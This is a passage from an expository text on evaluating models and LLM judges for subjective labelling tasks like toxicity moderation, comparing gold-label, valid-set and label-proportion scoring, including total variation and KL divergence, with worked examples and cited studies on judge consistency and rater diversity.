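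Evaluators should therefore report the score on clear comments separately. Here it is 63 out of 70, or 90%. Scoring by set membership is more useful when there are at least three labels. If a post is borderline between hateful and offensive, its valid set contains those two labels, and a model that labels it normal is still wrong.

Accepting either label also means that a model loses no marks for being inconsistent. It could label the map remark toxic on Monday and harmless on Tuesday, and both labels would be scored as correct. Someone whose comment was removed on Monday might reasonably object that the same comment would have been allowed a day later.

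Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that model judges' scores for the same text varied so much between runs that in the worst case they were almost arbitrary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models score responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, and also found too much variation for the ratings to be reliable. Those judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's answers somewhat random, so some variation was inevitable. But lowering the temperature may not solve the problem. Tamba (2026), as the title *Necessary but Not Sufficient* suggests, treats temperature control as only part of what makes a safety judge's verdicts reproducible.

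To detect inconsistency, the evaluator can have the model label each comment several times and report how often it gives the same label. She can also compare its labels for related comments. Suppose a model labels "You clearly can't read a map" toxic and "You're too thick to read a map" harmless. If both comments are borderline, each label is in its comment's valid set. The pair is still a mistake because the second comment is more insulting, just as it would be a mistake to label remark 100 toxic and remark 101 harmless.

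A model can also consistently give one group's answers. Suppose older raters would call all 30 indeterminate comments toxic and younger raters would call none of them toxic. A model that always gives the younger raters' answer has a valid-set score of 93%, the same as a model that agrees with each group half the time. A site that used the first model would never hide a comment that only its older users found toxic. The builder could detect this by measuring agreement with each group separately, since the model would match younger raters on all 30 comments and older raters on none. She can do this only if she has recorded the raters' ages.

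The valid set also doesn't show why an item has two answers. "Send the whole lot back" and the map remark both get the set {yes, no}, although one needs a missing fact and the other needs a cut-off. Suppose that 12 of the 30 indeterminate comments are ambiguous only because the model hasn't seen the thread. Once the evaluator supplies the thread, each has one correct answer. If the model gets six of them wrong and does as well as before on everything else, its score falls from 93% to 87%. The earlier score didn't reflect how badly the model used context, because any answer to those 12 comments counted as correct.

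Guerdan and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest that future tools could measure how much uncertainty is removed by each improvement, such as adding context, refining a definition or collecting more ratings. Few current evaluations separate the causes of uncertainty. Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers on evaluating models for subjective tasks and found that none explicitly tested whether a model could recognise an item's type of subjectivity, although a few compared performance across types.

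A builder can keep track of why an item has several answers by storing the reason for each one. For "Send the whole lot back", she would record "no if it is about bins, yes if it is about refugees", and for the map remark, that "yes" requires a low cut-off. If she later finds the thread or sets a cut-off, she can remove the answers that no longer apply without paying raters again. The stored reasons also allow a better test of models that can write more than one word. Khurana and colleagues think a model should identify the possible interpretations of an ambiguous text, and a reply that mentioned both bins and refugees would show that it had done so.

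### Scoring against label proportions

Another way to avoid a single gold label is to compare the model with the full split of rater votes. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic, the model can match them by giving a probability of 60% or answering yes in 60% of repeated runs. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest score is the difference between the two percentages, which statisticians call the total variation distance.

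This score rewards different behaviour from the other two. Suppose three models each get 63 of the 70 clear comments right, and 60% of raters said yes to each of the 30 indeterminate comments.

| What the model does on the 30 indeterminate comments | Gold-label score | Valid-set score | Average distance from the vote on those 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 93% | 93% | 40 points |
| Always says no | 63% | 93% | 60 points |
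| Says yes at random 60% of the time | 81% on average | 93% | 0 points |

The gold-label score is highest for the model that always gives the majority label, while the valid-set score is the same for all three. The distance is smallest for the model that answers at random, because over many runs its answers have the same proportions as the raters' votes. That model would suit a researcher who wants to predict how a panel will vote, but not a moderation system that has to treat the same comment the same way each time. A model that gives a probability of 60% every time would be just as close to the vote and would also be consistent, but a site using it would still need a rule for when to hide a comment.

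The raters' vote is a good target only if they resemble the people the system will serve and made few mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming both. If a model learned from a largely Dutch panel to predict 60% yes for "Cheesehead", a panel from Wisconsin would find that prediction badly wrong.

Small panels also make the target noisy. Suppose that 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, and that a model predicts 60%. With five raters, the model's prediction will differ from the share of the panel that calls it toxic by about 17 points on average, because the split among five people often differs from the split among all raters. With 100 raters, the average difference would be about four points. A model's distance from small panels is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how far a perfect model would be from panels of the same size.

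Proportions calculated from forced-choice votes also have the fault described earlier, since they can show 30% yes where 60% of people find yes reasonable. The choice of distance can reduce the damage. Many researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(h, j) = Σ h × log₂(h / j)

where h is the share of people who chose an answer, j is the judge's share for the same answer, and the sum is over all the answers. It is 0 when the proportions match, and it becomes very large if the judge almost never gives an answer that many people give.

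Suppose 30% of raters label a comment "yes", while one judge labels it "yes" 1% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. The judges are almost equally far from the human rate, at 29 and 30 percentage points. But the KL divergence KL(h‖j), where h is the human distribution and j is the judge's, is 1.12 bits for the first judge and 0.27 for the second, so the second scores much better. The gap is smaller with KL(j‖h), which gives 0.45 and 0.28 bits.

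In the eight-model version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues found that KL(h, j) was often the best way to choose a judge when only forced-choice votes were available, and that the reversed version did worse. Choosing judges by KL(h, j) worked nearly as well as using response sets until people's β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, while using measures such as kappa worked poorly even at lower values. This may be because forced choice understates how many people would accept the less popular answer, and KL(h, j) most heavily penalises judges that rarely give that answer. In the 30–40–30 example, the judge that answers yes 60% of the time is the one closer to the share of people who find yes reasonable.

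A model can closely match the proportions of labels without representing minority views. If a group makes up 5% of the panel and only its members call a comment toxic, a model that ignores the group is off by only five percentage points. Khurana and colleagues therefore separate three aims that a single distance measure tends to conflate: predicting people's judgments accurately, matching how common each opinion is, and representing all perspectives, including rare ones. To find out whether a model represents the 5%, an evaluator has to compare its predictions with that group's own answers.
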